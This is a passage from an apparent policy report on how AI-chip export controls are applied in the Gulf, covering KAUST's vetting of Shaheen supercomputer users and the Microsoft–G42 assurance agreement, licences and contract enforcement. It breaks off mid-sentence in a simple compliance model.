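An operator that doesn't record citizenship can't apply a nationality rule if a government later imposes one. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a paper by KAUST's third-party security consultant, Alvarez & Marsal, reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its customers were foreign, so it cut off all of them the same day. KAUST asks for citizenship in its project forms, so it would at least know whom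 such an order covered.

The next check is against the Consolidated Screening List, a searchable online list that combines the US government's lists of restricted parties, including the Entity List. KAUST screens both organisations and individuals, and normally refuses any that match. If a party appears only on the Unverified List, which BIS uses for parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm, KAUST's computing committee may admit it case by case, with the approval of the university's lawyers. The previous terms, from March 2024 (KAUST, 2024), had no such exception.

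At KAUST, according to a job advertisement, an export compliance manager in the general counsel's office screens Shaheen's users against government lists and licence conditions, reviews their access requests and keeps the evidence. The manager also screens administrators, which is sensible because they can usually read other users' files and create accounts.

List screening requires judgement because Arabic and Chinese names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. A search for exact matches would miss people, while a looser search would also turn up people who merely share a listed person's name. The passport copy that outside users must upload should help to tell them apart, though those wrongly matched still have to wait. KAUST's procedures set no interval for repeating the check, and an employer that was not on the list when the hydrologist applied could be on it a year later.

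### What the project is for

The hydrologist can't use the machine until she belongs to an approved project. KAUST's *Production Project Proposal Shaheen III CPU* (2025) requires the principal investigator to give the employer and citizenship of every investigator, user and outside collaborator, including collaborators who never intend to log in.

The investigator also answers seven yes-or-no questions about export controls. Two cover military, intelligence or weapons research, and others cover secrecy agreements and export-controlled documents. KAUST (2025) uses the same questions for Ibex. They seem to be a recent addition, because the December 2024 version of the Shaheen form goes straight from the terms on publications to the investigators' details (KAUST, 2024).

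The questions appear under the heading "Fundamental Research Questionnaire", which refers to an exemption in American export law. The law generally exempts the results of research that scientists intend to publish, provided they have not accepted certain restrictions on the research. KAUST therefore asks whether the team has agreed to limit participants by nationality, and the same form collects everyone's citizenship. The two requests are compatible only because the exemption covers research results and not hardware, so a groundwater study can be exempt even when the computer it runs on is controlled.

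The applicant certifies all the answers and promises to immediately report changes, such as a new position or source of funding. KAUST could check some of its own professors' answers against the grants it administers, but it would have much less information for checking answers from a project from Riyadh.

KAUST then reviews the project itself, as described in *Shaheen III Access* (Hadri, 2025), a set of training slides from its supercomputing laboratory. Laboratory staff check whether the software is ready to run at scale, specialists in the field then assess the science, and the Research Computing Allocation Committee makes the final decision at a monthly review. The specialists may work at KAUST or elsewhere, and the applicant may suggest some and ask KAUST to exclude others.

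Proposal review is probably KAUST's best check on what its machine is used for, even though it began as a way to share out scarce computing time. The proposal has to name the software, describe the method and justify the number of processor hours. An expert reviewing a groundwater proposal would notice if the team wanted to run explosion-modelling software or asked for fifty times the computing the problem needs. A commercial cloud company seldom gets such a document from a customer, let alone has an independent expert read it. But the reviewers see only a plan, so a dishonest applicant could submit a good groundwater proposal and then run something else.

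KAUST's own faculty face less scrutiny. They can get up to 2 million processor-core hours for a "development" project after a technical review, without going to the committee. That is enough to run 100 of Shaheen's nodes for about four days. KAUST also limits the CPU partition to a list of research fields, but the list includes data science and "industrial and economic development", so this restriction can't exclude much.

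### Logging in and running a job

The hydrologist now applies for her own account. On the CPU partition she sets up a one-time password by scanning a code with her phone, and she connects through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link into KAUST's network. KAUST's *VPN Required* attributes the VPN requirement to the university's own cybersecurity rules and those of the NCA, the Saudi cybersecurity regulator, so it does not come from the export licence.

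The route to the GPU partition is longer. Someone working off campus has to:

1. Connect to a dedicated VPN.
2. Open a virtual desktop in a web browser, with a password and confirmation through Duo, a two-factor login service.
3. Connect from the virtual desktop to a gateway machine.
4. Connect from there to the GPU partition and enter the password again.

According to KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026), GPU users have separate login names beginning with "s-", and their working files are on encrypted storage. A virtual desktop shows the user the screen of a computer inside KAUST's network. An operator can set it up to block users from copying files out, though KAUST's public instructions do not mention this limit.

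All these steps check the user's identity. They make a stolen password nearly useless, because the thief would also need the owner's phone, but they do much less to stop an owner who chooses to help a restricted person. KAUST forbids anyone to use another person's account, but the hydrologist could log in and hand the keyboard to her Iranian colleague, or run his program for him and email him the results. Alvarez & Marsal use the term "vicarious use" for the wider problem of authorised customers who serve other people, and concede that it is hard to observe as it happens.

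Once inside, she submits her work to SLURM, a scheduler that queues jobs and assigns them to processors. On the GPU partition, a job gets whole nodes of four chips each and can run for up to 24 hours. Each user can have up to 64 GPUs and has to justify a request for more. KAUST presumably set the limit for fairness, but it also caps how many GPUs an impostor could use before anyone had to approve a request. Sixty-four of these GPUs come to about a twelfth of the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

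A scheduler can record who submitted each job, when it ran and how many chips it used, but not what the job was for. The software a job uses gives little indication of its purpose either. KAUST's administrators normally install software, but they check requests mainly for copyright problems, and users they turn down may install the program themselves if that breaks no other rule. KAUST is freer than most cloud companies to investigate further. Under its March 2024 terms, users consented to monitoring and recording and gave up any expectation of privacy.

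The checks continue after the first job. At least every three months, the principal investigator has to report all the project's activity on the CPU partition, its progress against the work plan and any extra resources it needs. KAUST can compare the report with the scheduler's records, and should notice if a project that claims to have only analysed old results has been running jobs on hundreds of nodes. KAUST also disables CPU accounts that nobody has used for 60 days, which leaves fewer forgotten accounts for an intruder or a former colleague to take over. Ibex accounts have no such limit and last as long as the user remains in the university's directory.

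### Chinese researchers and the GPU partition

Much less is public about who may use the GPUs. KAUST refers users to a "GPU access policy" but does not appear to have published it. The only example KAUST gives of a rule is that users' access is restricted while they are travelling in a D:5 country. It is not publicly known whether the policy also restricts users by nationality.

The travel rule is based on location, so a Saudi professor would lose access while at a conference in Beijing, whatever her passport, employer or research. KAUST hasn't explained how it enforces this. It could block connections from internet addresses in D:5 countries, but a commercial VPN would let the professor appear to be in Dubai. It might also use what it knows about its employees' trips. In another job advertisement, KAUST makes an export control officer responsible for international travel and visiting researchers.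 Beyond those two methods, the rule depends on travellers obeying it.

Nationality is the more sensitive question because so many of KAUST's researchers are Chinese. In October 2023, the Financial Times reported that staff feared the university would lose the American chips because of its Chinese ties (Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues, 2023, *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips*, reposted by TodayHeadline). According to the article, 20% of students, 34% of postdoctoral researchers and 9% of faculty were Chinese. One KAUST professor had just launched an Arabic language model, AceGPT, with two institutions in Shenzhen. KAUST replied that the model was an individual project that had not run on Shaheen II, the previous machine, and that nobody could use its computers without "strict, internationally compliant controls".

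In 2024 KAUST's new president, Edward Byrne, signalled that the university would cut ties with China if they endangered its access to American chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. But ending a partnership with a laboratory in Shenzhen would not itself bar a Chinese postdoc in Thuwal from the machine, and the procedures KAUST issued that October still admitted Chinese nationals to the CPU partition.

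American law does not obviously require KAUST to keep the postdoc off the GPUs. The postdoc has a Saudi employer and so passes the headquarters test. A nationality rule would therefore have to come from the licence or from KAUST's own caution. BIS would have reason to want such a rule. Chorzempa, an analyst, suggested to DW that Chinese AI specialists who could not come to the United States might get access to chips by working in the Middle East, and expected this to be a key American concern. A researcher who learns to train large models in Thuwal can take the skill home, and checking the inventory of chips would not reveal this.

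What KAUST has published doesn't show whether it excludes Chinese nationals from the GPUs. If it does, about a third of its postdocs can't use its most powerful machine, going by the 2023 figures. If it doesn't, its main safeguards are screening, project review and the travel rule.

### Who bears the cost

KAUST pays for the compliance staff, the consultant and the extra computer systems. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that a typical large AI project starting from scratch needs 12 to 36 months to begin verified operation, and that compliance accounts for a single-digit percentage of the total cost of ownership. The firm sells this kind of work and has an interest in making it look affordable. It considers qualified people harder to find than money. KAUST probably had an easier start than most, because it could adapt a review committee that had existed since 2009.

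The burden on researchers is mostly time. CPU use is free for KAUST's own teams, but an investigator has to fill in the forms, wait for the monthly review and write a report every quarter. Each additional citizenship on the team could cause another delay. This gives the investigator a reason to choose collaborators whose citizenship won't cause trouble, and refusal statistics wouldn't show this happening.

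An operator can avoid much of the vetting by refusing all outsiders. KAUST did so with Orix, a rented cluster of 128 H100 and H200 chips that it offered its researchers for a limited period in 2026. KAUST's *Cloud Request on Orix* (2026) requires applicants to agree that no external collaborator will take part in the project, even informally. This rule excludes outsiders whatever their nationality or location, including Saudis in Saudi Arabia. KAUST logs all use and admits only people it has individually approved. The form asks for a KAUST identity number but not for citizenship, which the university presumably already has on file.

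The controls are hardest on a person whom KAUST refuses because of citizenship. The Iranian hydrologist can't regain access by answering more questions or accepting closer monitoring, because nobody suspects her of anything specific. The procedures provide no appeal and don't require KAUST to give reasons, and whether discrimination law would help her depends on the country. Even a researcher inside KAUST can't simply buy a GPU for the office instead, because KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure* also requires an export review for high-performance GPUs, down to a single workstation card. A postdoc on a short contract who loses access has to find a project that doesn't need the machine, or get a colleague to run the calculations, which the access rules are supposed to prevent.

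## What have Microsoft and G42 promised, and how much of it is public?

KAUST has published many of its access rules but not its export licence. Microsoft and G42 have not published the licences for their chips in the Emirates or the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement of 2024, the contract that governs G42's conduct. Outsiders have to infer the agreement's terms from company statements, news reports and accounts of the CSIS visit, which sometimes conflict.

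### Who controls G42

G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi that builds data centres, rents out computing power and develops AI models, including the Arabic-English model Jais. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. According to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024), his private investment firm is G42's parent company. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) instead describes G42 as a firm that the Emirati government controls. Because a serving security official is in charge, the difference between private and government control may matter little in practice, though it could matter in court. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake hold minority stakes.

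G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave up American citizenship for Emirati citizenship. The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal* links him and several colleagues to DarkMatter, an Emirati hacking firm that employed former spies. Xiao also led a company that helped launch ToTok, a social media app that American intelligence agencies considered an Emirati spying tool. CSIS adds that DarkMatter was wound up after a scandal in 2019 and that G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. American officials therefore had reason to worry about how G42 itself might use AI chips, as well as about China.

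### G42's break with Chinese companies

By 2023 G42 had Chinese suppliers, partners and investments. Huawei, a telecoms company under US sanctions, had supplied equipment for its data centres. The Wire China reports that G42 set up a $10 billion investment fund, 42X, that year and hired a former executive of the Chinese retailer JD.com to run its Shanghai office. The fund took a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. G42 also had ties to BGI, a Chinese genetics company with subsidiaries on a US blacklist, and employed an executive who had worked for Yitu, which sells facial recognition to China's security services.

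Washington pressed G42 to choose between the United States and China. Bloomberg's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) describes an unpublished 2023 understanding in which G42 told BIS that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment. In the same year, the CIA sent an experienced officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to judge whether the United States could trust G42. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that Emirati officials learned through Gannon what Washington expected of them. By that December, Xiao had decided that G42 "cannot work with both sides," as he told the Financial Times in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023).

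G42 representatives told CSIS that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, and Microsoft officials said their staff had seen workers removing Huawei machines. One G42 representative admitted that much of the hardware had already lost a good deal of its value, so G42 gave up less than the stated amount.

G42's financial break with China is less convincing. G42 said it had sold its stakes in ByteDance and two Chinese hardware makers, xFusion and Honor, in November 2023. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Tahnoon oversees. Scrapping Huawei equipment makes a hidden backdoor in a data centre less likely, but moving shares between two of Tahnoon's companies leaves him with the same Chinese business interests. CSIS notes that e&, the Emirati telecoms company that owned 40% of G42's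 data-centre subsidiary Khazna as of 2021, was still signing agreements with Huawei in 2024.

G42 has also been accused of misconduct before the break. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on China, accused Xiao of links to companies that support the Chinese military and human rights abuses. G42 denied it, according to Quartz. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* makes a more serious claim, citing an October 2025 Financial Times article: US intelligence officials reportedly caught G42 providing American technology that helped to improve Chinese missiles. But that article's headline refers to Emirati technology, so it is unclear whether G42 passed on anything that American export controls covered.

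### The agreement of April 2024

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies also signed the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Microsoft called the first binding agreement of its kind.

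The agreement's name is misleading, because the parties are two companies. Both governments advised on the text, but The New York Times reported at the time that the United States and the UAE had not signed an accord of their own. Even G42 has been imprecise about who signed. In July 2026 Talal Al Kaissi, the head of Core42, said that the UAE had signed the assurance agreement, according to The National.

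Who signed the agreement affects who can complain if it is broken. Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), which carries a Reuters interview with Smith, reports that each company must give security assurances to its own government. On that account, G42 makes its promises to Microsoft and to Abu Dhabi, and Washington relies on Microsoft. Neither company has said whether either government could enforce the agreement itself.

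Microsoft gave its fullest description of the agreement in November 2025. It said that the agreement covers network and building security, compliance with export controls, technology transfers, data protection, responsible use of AI and customer checks, and that both companies at least match American standards in these areas. Microsoft's description lists these topics without giving the detailed terms, so a reader cannot tell, for example, how far G42 must trace a customer's owners or how soon it must report a breach.

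Microsoft executives gave Reuters more detail in May 2024. G42 has to find out who is using Microsoft's technology and may not let Chinese companies train AI models with it. G42 also has to comply with American rules as they change, so the November 2026 rule on remote access has presumably added to its contractual duties. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft could then seize G42's assets in many countries without going through the Emirati courts.

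The penalties are the most concrete term that either company has disclosed. They give the agreement some force, because a London award is much easier to collect abroad than a claim that depends on a judge in Abu Dhabi. But the claimant would be Microsoft, which owns part of G42, rents data centres from it and has its own president on G42's board.

The New York Times reports several further terms without saying who described them:

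- G42 must stop using Huawei's telecoms equipment.
- It must get permission before sharing its technology with other governments or armed forces. CSIS understands that this permission has to come from Microsoft.
- It may not use the technology for surveillance.
- Microsoft may audit how G42 uses its technology.

As reported, the surveillance ban applies to the technology G42 gets through the deal. It would not stop G42 from doing surveillance work for the Emirati state on other machines. The newspaper describes the company as deeply embedded in the country's security apparatus.

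The companies planned the deal in two phases. In the first, G42 could use computing power in Microsoft's Emirati data centre and sell Microsoft services that ran on it. The second might involve transferring chips and model weights to G42. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, said that the April agreement did not authorise any such transfer. Smith told Reuters that the companies had yet to work out how to protect weights, because nobody could keep them encrypted while a model was running. One option was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with its own entry restrictions.

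Neither company has said whether it built the vault. By November 2025 Microsoft was using its chips in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Microsoft, rather than G42, presumably held copies of some valuable weights there.

### Licences and chip quantities

Microsoft still needed export licences despite the agreement. Axios reported in December 2024 that the US government had approved the export of advanced AI chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the Emirates. Two unnamed sources said the licence required Microsoft to keep out personnel from D:5 countries and anyone on the Entity List. The exclusions covered people physically in China, the Chinese government and anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China. A third source said the licence also excluded people under US Treasury sanctions, and dated the approval to September.

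These terms combine at least four of the tests for a restricted person: location, employer, headquarters and listing. They may also include citizenship, depending on what "from" a D:5 country means. A Chinese researcher who lives in Saudi Arabia and works for a Saudi university would be excluded if "from" refers to citizenship, but probably not if it refers to residence. The licence seems to restrict remote access as well as entry to the building, because a person in Shanghai could only use a data centre in Abu Dhabi remotely.

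Two of the sources said that the licence also forbids using the chips to train models for people from D:5 countries. This goes beyond the access ban because it would stop an Emirati company from training a model for a Chinese client. It apparently would not stop the company from running a finished model for that client. Microsoft and G42 executives told CSIS that the new data centres were mainly for running models, so the reported wording may not cover their main use.

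In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed how many chips its licences allowed. Under the Biden administration it had accumulated a mix of Nvidia A100s, H100s and H200s equivalent to 21,500 A100s, an older chip. Licences approved in September 2025 let it ship newer Nvidia GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. The total is equivalent to 81,900 A100s, or about 26,000 H100s on BIS's measure of processing performance. That is roughly a quarter of what the three data centres CSIS described could hold. Microsoft said the 2025 licences were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards" but did not describe them.

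Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reports Smith's statement that Microsoft had been on the verge of running out of computing capacity in the country. An operator that short of capacity has a strong reason to accept whatever conditions BIS attaches to chip exports.

G42's own approvals are harder to follow. Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the US government had approved sales of Nvidia chips to G42 earlier that year and that G42 was beginning to install a large order of H100s. In October 2025 the Trump administration approved more chip exports to the Emirates, but reportedly only for American companies, not G42. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) quotes a spokesperson's response that G42's controls provided "verifiable assurance against diversion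 or misuse".

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". A GB300 is many times as powerful as an A100, so this allowance was much larger than Microsoft's, though the Middle East Institute calls it modest beside the roughly 500,000 chips that a one-gigawatt data centre would need. The department did not publish the requirements. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports the department as saying that BIS was "engaging" with the companies about them, which suggests that officials announced the approval before settling every detail.

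In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador to Washington said the first shipments of Nvidia chips had arrived. Microsoft already had thousands in the country, so he presumably meant chips sent under the newer deals. Two months later BIS exempted G42 from needing individual licences until April 2027.

### Which terms are public

The table separates what the companies and officials have said on the record from what journalists and analysts have reported. "Agreement" means the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, and "2024 licence" means the licence Axios described.

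| Question | On the record | Journalists, without a named source | CSIS, from interviews and G42 documents | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is excluded? | Agreement: Chinese companies may not train models, and G42 must check its customers | 2024 licence: personnel from D:5 countries, people in China, the Chinese government, staff of China-based organisations, parties on the Entity List or under Treasury sanctions | Entity List restrictions and extra checks on customers that train the most advanced models | Whether citizenship counts, and whether later licences use the same list |
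| Who audits? | BIS monitors G42's compliance with the 2025 approval | Agreement: Microsoft may audit G42 | Licence requirements include "conformity inspections" | How often anyone audits, and who sees the results |
| Who may terminate? | Nothing disclosed | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Whether Microsoft, G42 or a government can end the agreement, and what would then happen to the chips |
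| What penalty follows? | Agreement: financial penalties, with arbitration in London | 2023 understanding: possible punitive measures by Washington | G42 must notify BIS of non-compliance | The amounts, and which breaches lead to a penalty |
| How long do the duties last? | Agreement: G42 must follow American rules as they change | Nothing reported | Licence requirements include keeping records | The agreement's end date, and whether it outlasts Microsoft's investment |

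The exclusions are the best-documented part of the arrangement, but most of the detail comes from three unnamed sources who described to Axios a licence now more than two years old. Almost nothing is public about how the arrangement could end. For example, if Microsoft sold its shares in G42, an outsider could not tell whether G42 would still have any obligations to Microsoft.

Reports of outside checks on G42 are similarly vague. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, another summary of the Wall Street Journal investigation, says that Tahnoon agreed to outside compliance checks but does not say who would carry them out. Semafor reported that G42 had hired US Defense Department contractors to attack its data centres' defences and find weaknesses. This is a useful test of whether an intruder could get in, but it would not reveal a restricted customer whom G42 had admitted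 by mistake or on purpose.

### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 keeps its controlled chips in what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, a secured part of its infrastructure with its own rules for staff and customers. Al Kaissi says the design grew out of the assurance agreement and was heavily influenced by the US government and Microsoft. G42 lists the environment's main elements as physical and network access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and separation of the controlled machines from the rest. These elements follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls.

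Some of this clearly exists. The CSIS group toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft, and G42 showed the group documents listing more than 100 controls from the NIST catalogue. The group found the claims plausible and typical of commercial data centres, but said it could not fully verify them. It disclosed in its report that the Emirati government paid for some members' travel and accommodation, though not for the research or writing.

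Semafor's unnamed sources described G42's sites in more detail in 2024. They said the computers were on separate systems from the security cameras and cooling, so that an attacker could not break into one through the other. G42 screened customers, workers and visitors, and did not let Chinese nationals work there. It also recorded activity throughout the building so that it could notice a jump in computing use, which might mean a customer was training a very large model. G42 could not tell from such a jump who would receive the model.

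On 23 February 2026 G42 announced a more ambitious plan, the Assurance Compute Framework. It was connected to Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the AI supply chain. The first main part of the plan is a "common operating picture", a continuously updated record of where the chips are, who controls them and what authorised purpose they are being used for. The second would use cryptography to track the chips' work down to individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

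The common operating picture would be a real improvement on the twice-yearly reports that BIS used to require from validated data centres, but G42 announced only an "intent to develop and implement" the framework. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the system in the present tense, stating that cryptography tracks every token and workload and that monitoring is continuous. The embassy may be describing later progress or presenting the plan as if it had already been carried out. In July 2026 Al Kaissi said, "We are still going to implement what we designed." He was answering people who expected G42 to relax its controls, so his remark does not show how much of the system was running.

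Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, made the boldest claim for the framework. He told the House foreign affairs committee that G42 had agreed to build a system that could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was improperly using its clusters in the Emirates (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). But he said only that the system "could" do this, and he called it a pilot for a potential model that a large company was adopting voluntarily. If the framework is only voluntary, G42 could legally drop it, unless BIS has also made it a licence condition or Microsoft has written it into the contract.

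Total transparency would also conflict with what G42 sells. Core42 offers "sovereign" cloud services to governments and regulated industries that don't want foreign authorities reading their data. G42 told CSIS that its software encrypts everything on these systems, so a foreign government could legally force a cloud company to hand over the data but couldn't read it. G42 can keep both promises only if American officials see records of the computing but not its content. They might learn that a customer used 2,000 chips for a month, but would still depend on G42's customer checks to know who the customer was and what it was doing.

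### The dispute over whether this is enough

Congress first complained that it knew too little. In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, said the executive branch had not given lawmakers a comprehensive briefing. On 10 July he and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. The letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), makes two main requests.

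McCaul and Moolenaar wanted the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the US intelligence agencies, to assess G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and army, and the risk that hardware or research would reach China through the partnership. They asked to see the results before G42 received any technology, services or research. They also wanted officials to brief them on the intelligence and the planned safeguards before the second phase, which they said would need "significantly more robust" protections than the first.

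Moolenaar's committee acknowledged that the deal could be very positive for American business and for relations with the Emirates, but warned that technology might reach China through a backdoor. The lawmakers did not ask the government to stop the deal. It is not publicly known whether the intelligence council produced the assessment. If Axios' source is right about the date, the government approved Microsoft's licence about two months after the letter.

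Microsoft says that it consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses of Congress while drafting the agreement and changed the text in response. This is consistent with McCaul's complaint, which was about the executive branch, and his letter mentions "numerous productive conversations" with Microsoft. But a company's private briefings are a poor substitute for the government's own intelligence, particularly when the company wants the deal to go through.

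The Biden administration mainly defended the deal as a way to pull G42 away from China. Raimondo said that officials had been extensively briefed and that nobody could be in both the American and Chinese camps on emerging technology. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*, reports that the White House saw the removal of Huawei as a major benefit. This is a decent argument for making some deal, and the scrapped hardware supports it, but it does not show that this deal's safeguards would stop a capable spy.

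CSIS doubted that the security measures in commercial data centres, which mostly defend against criminals and breaches of privacy, would stop a determined state. It cited research by the think tank RAND which found that neither American nor Emirati companies were protecting model weights well enough. Smith presented Microsoft as the trusted American guardian of the technology, but shortly before the G42 deal a US government review board had sharply criticised the company over a hack in which Chinese attackers obtained data from senior officials. Some of the risk would therefore exist at a data centre in Virginia too, though one abroad adds risks from local staff and a foreign government.

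The Trump administration has been more dismissive of the critics. *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who in March 2026 called fears that the Emirates would divert chips to China "bogus". Sacks argued that Iran, which was attacking the Emirates at the time, would not be bombing Emirati data centres if they served China. This is weak evidence about access to chips, because Iran's choice of targets reflects the Emirates' alliance with Washington and does not show whether a Chinese company is renting computing power through a subsidiary. Helberg gave a more measured defence, telling the House committee that the Emirati government had worked to address American concerns about particular transactions involving China, and that the US has similar concerns about most of its partners.

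After the July 2026 rule, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said the UAE had been a great partner in the war with Iran but had not necessarily shown that it could keep a data centre secure. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, which the Hindustan Times reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, quotes him along with critics concerned about the money Tahnoon has paid to the president's family business.

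Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for a 49% stake. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, said the deal smelled like an illegal pay-to-play scheme. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS at the Commerce Department, replied that he had not discussed chips for the Emirates with the Trump family or the company's executives. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

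None of this shows that a restricted person has used G42's chips, but outsiders can't read the conditions and have to take the administration's word that they are rigorous. Senate Banking Democrats raise a related objection to the Assurance Compute Framework, arguing that G42 could define standards that help it buy more chips instead of standards that keep chips from adversaries. G42 says it developed the underlying environment under the guidance of both governments. That offers some reassurance, but the company would still run the system that records its own compliance.

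Al Kaissi said the suggestion that easier access to chips would make G42 less careful "makes no sense and is inaccurate". In late 2024, a G42 executive had been more candid with CSIS about the pressure to relax, saying that compliance had made the company's costs too high and that it was losing customers to competitors with looser controls. The executive wanted Washington to standardise the requirements and apply them to companies everywhere rather than drop them.

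## What makes an operator keep its promise once the chips have arrived?

The G42 executive who told CSIS that compliance was driving customers away described a pressure that every operator faces once its chips are running. Idle processors earn nothing, screening costs money, and a restricted customer with few other places to go may pay well above the market price. An operator resists this pressure partly because its contracts and American law require it to. The stronger reason is probably that it wants to buy more chips, and the United States can stop a future shipment far more easily than it can recover an old one.

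### What a contract can do

An American company might supply chips to an operator in the Gulf that promises in return to keep restricted persons from using them. The promise can create duties that American export law does not impose. For example, it can cover a Chinese-owned customer that rents too little computing power to come under the November 2026 rule.

An audit clause lets the supplier inspect customer records, job logs and the chips without first proving that anything is wrong. Without one, the supplier would usually need some evidence of a breach to start legal proceedings, and would have to start them to see the operator's documents.

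Suspension is the fastest remedy, since the supplier can act without going to court. Its effect depends on what the supplier still controls. Microsoft runs its own machines in the Emirates and could close a customer's account in minutes. A company that has sold its servers outright can withhold only repairs, spare parts and software updates, and the chips may run for a long time without them.

Damages are less straightforward because they normally compensate the claimant for its own loss. If the operator rents chips to a forbidden laboratory, the supplier may struggle to show a loss, because the operator paid for the hardware in full. Companies often avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on a sum payable for each breach. English courts enforce such a sum unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party claiming it, and a supplier that could lose its export licences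 over a breach has a strong interest in preventing one. The financial penalties in Microsoft's agreement with G42 may work this way, but whether English law governs them isn't public. More than 170 countries, including the UAE, have agreed under the New York Convention of 1958 to enforce foreign arbitration awards, which would include one made in London.

### Where contracts fall short

A contract binds only the parties to it. The US government, which has the most at stake, generally can't sue on an agreement between two companies. English law lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the parties meant the term to benefit that outsider, but Microsoft and G42 haven't published their contract. The restricted customer has no contract with the supplier, so the agreement doesn't bind it either. Enforcement is therefore left to the supplier, which may not want to quarrel with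 a major client.

No remedy is available until someone detects the breach, and a restricted person who hides behind a shell company is trying to prevent that. Even when a breach is discovered, the damages are hard to calculate. If a military laboratory gets a better model a year earlier than it otherwise would, the harm falls on governments and the public rather than on the supplier bringing the claim, and an arbitrator has no market price for the year gained.

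Delay matters most when the customer is training a model. A customer might rent 5,000 chips in January, finish training in March and copy the weights to its own servers in Shenzhen. The supplier's auditors might not find out until June, and a tribunal might not hear the case until the following year. The tribunal could award money and order the operator to delete any copies it still holds, but it couldn't undo the training or recover the customer's copy. An emergency order would help only if somebody noticed by March. A customer that rents chips to run a finished model is easier to deal with, because it loses the benefit on the day the operator cuts it off.

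### Subtenants, resellers and new owners

An operator might rent 2,000 chips to a reseller in Dubai. The reseller then rents half of them to a software firm in Singapore, which lets a client in Shanghai use them. The supplier can claim against the operator, and the operator against the reseller, but neither has a contract with the client. Lawyers often use a "flow-down" clause, which requires each customer to impose the same restrictions on the next, but this relies on the Singaporean firm to police its own client. A supplier gets better protection by banning subletting without its consent, or by making the operator liable for what happens further down the chain, which gives the operator a reason to ask who the reseller's customers are. As National Law Review explains, the November 2026 rule also covers access through an intermediary, so an operator above the threshold can't avoid it by dealing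 only with the reseller.

Export law is more useful when somebody sells the servers themselves, because American jurisdiction follows the goods to the new owner. A licence authorises only the transaction the applicant described, according to BIS's FAQ *Can you provide some examples of conditions that were included on licenses*. The buyer may not resell the goods, or let nationals of an embargoed country use them, if the applicant didn't ask for permission.

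If a Chinese group bought all the shares in an operator, the operator would still own the same servers and have the same contracts, but the new parent would choose the managers who carry them out. A supplier therefore needs a change-of-control clause, which lets it approve the buyer or end the agreement. BIS's *Issuance of licenses*, the EAR's section on licences, lets a company named on a licence change its name with BIS's approval, but requires a new application for a merger or other change of ownership. That requirement doesn't apply to an operator that never needed a licence. The November 2026 rule covers part of this gap because it also binds later holders of the chips.

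### Why leverage shifts on delivery

Before delivery, the operator has to satisfy both the supplier and BIS to get any chips. After delivery, the supplier and BIS rely on a contract and legal threats to make the operator keep its promises. BIS can revoke a licence without notice, and it treats a licence obtained through a false statement as void from the start. Neither step recovers servers already in Abu Dhabi, but BIS can still withhold the next shipment.

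A simple model shows when that would be enough. Suppose an operator cares only about money. It gains an amount *G* by serving a restricted customer, loses an amount *L* if somebody catches it, and thinks the probability of this is *p*. The operator complies if

*p* × *L* > *G*,

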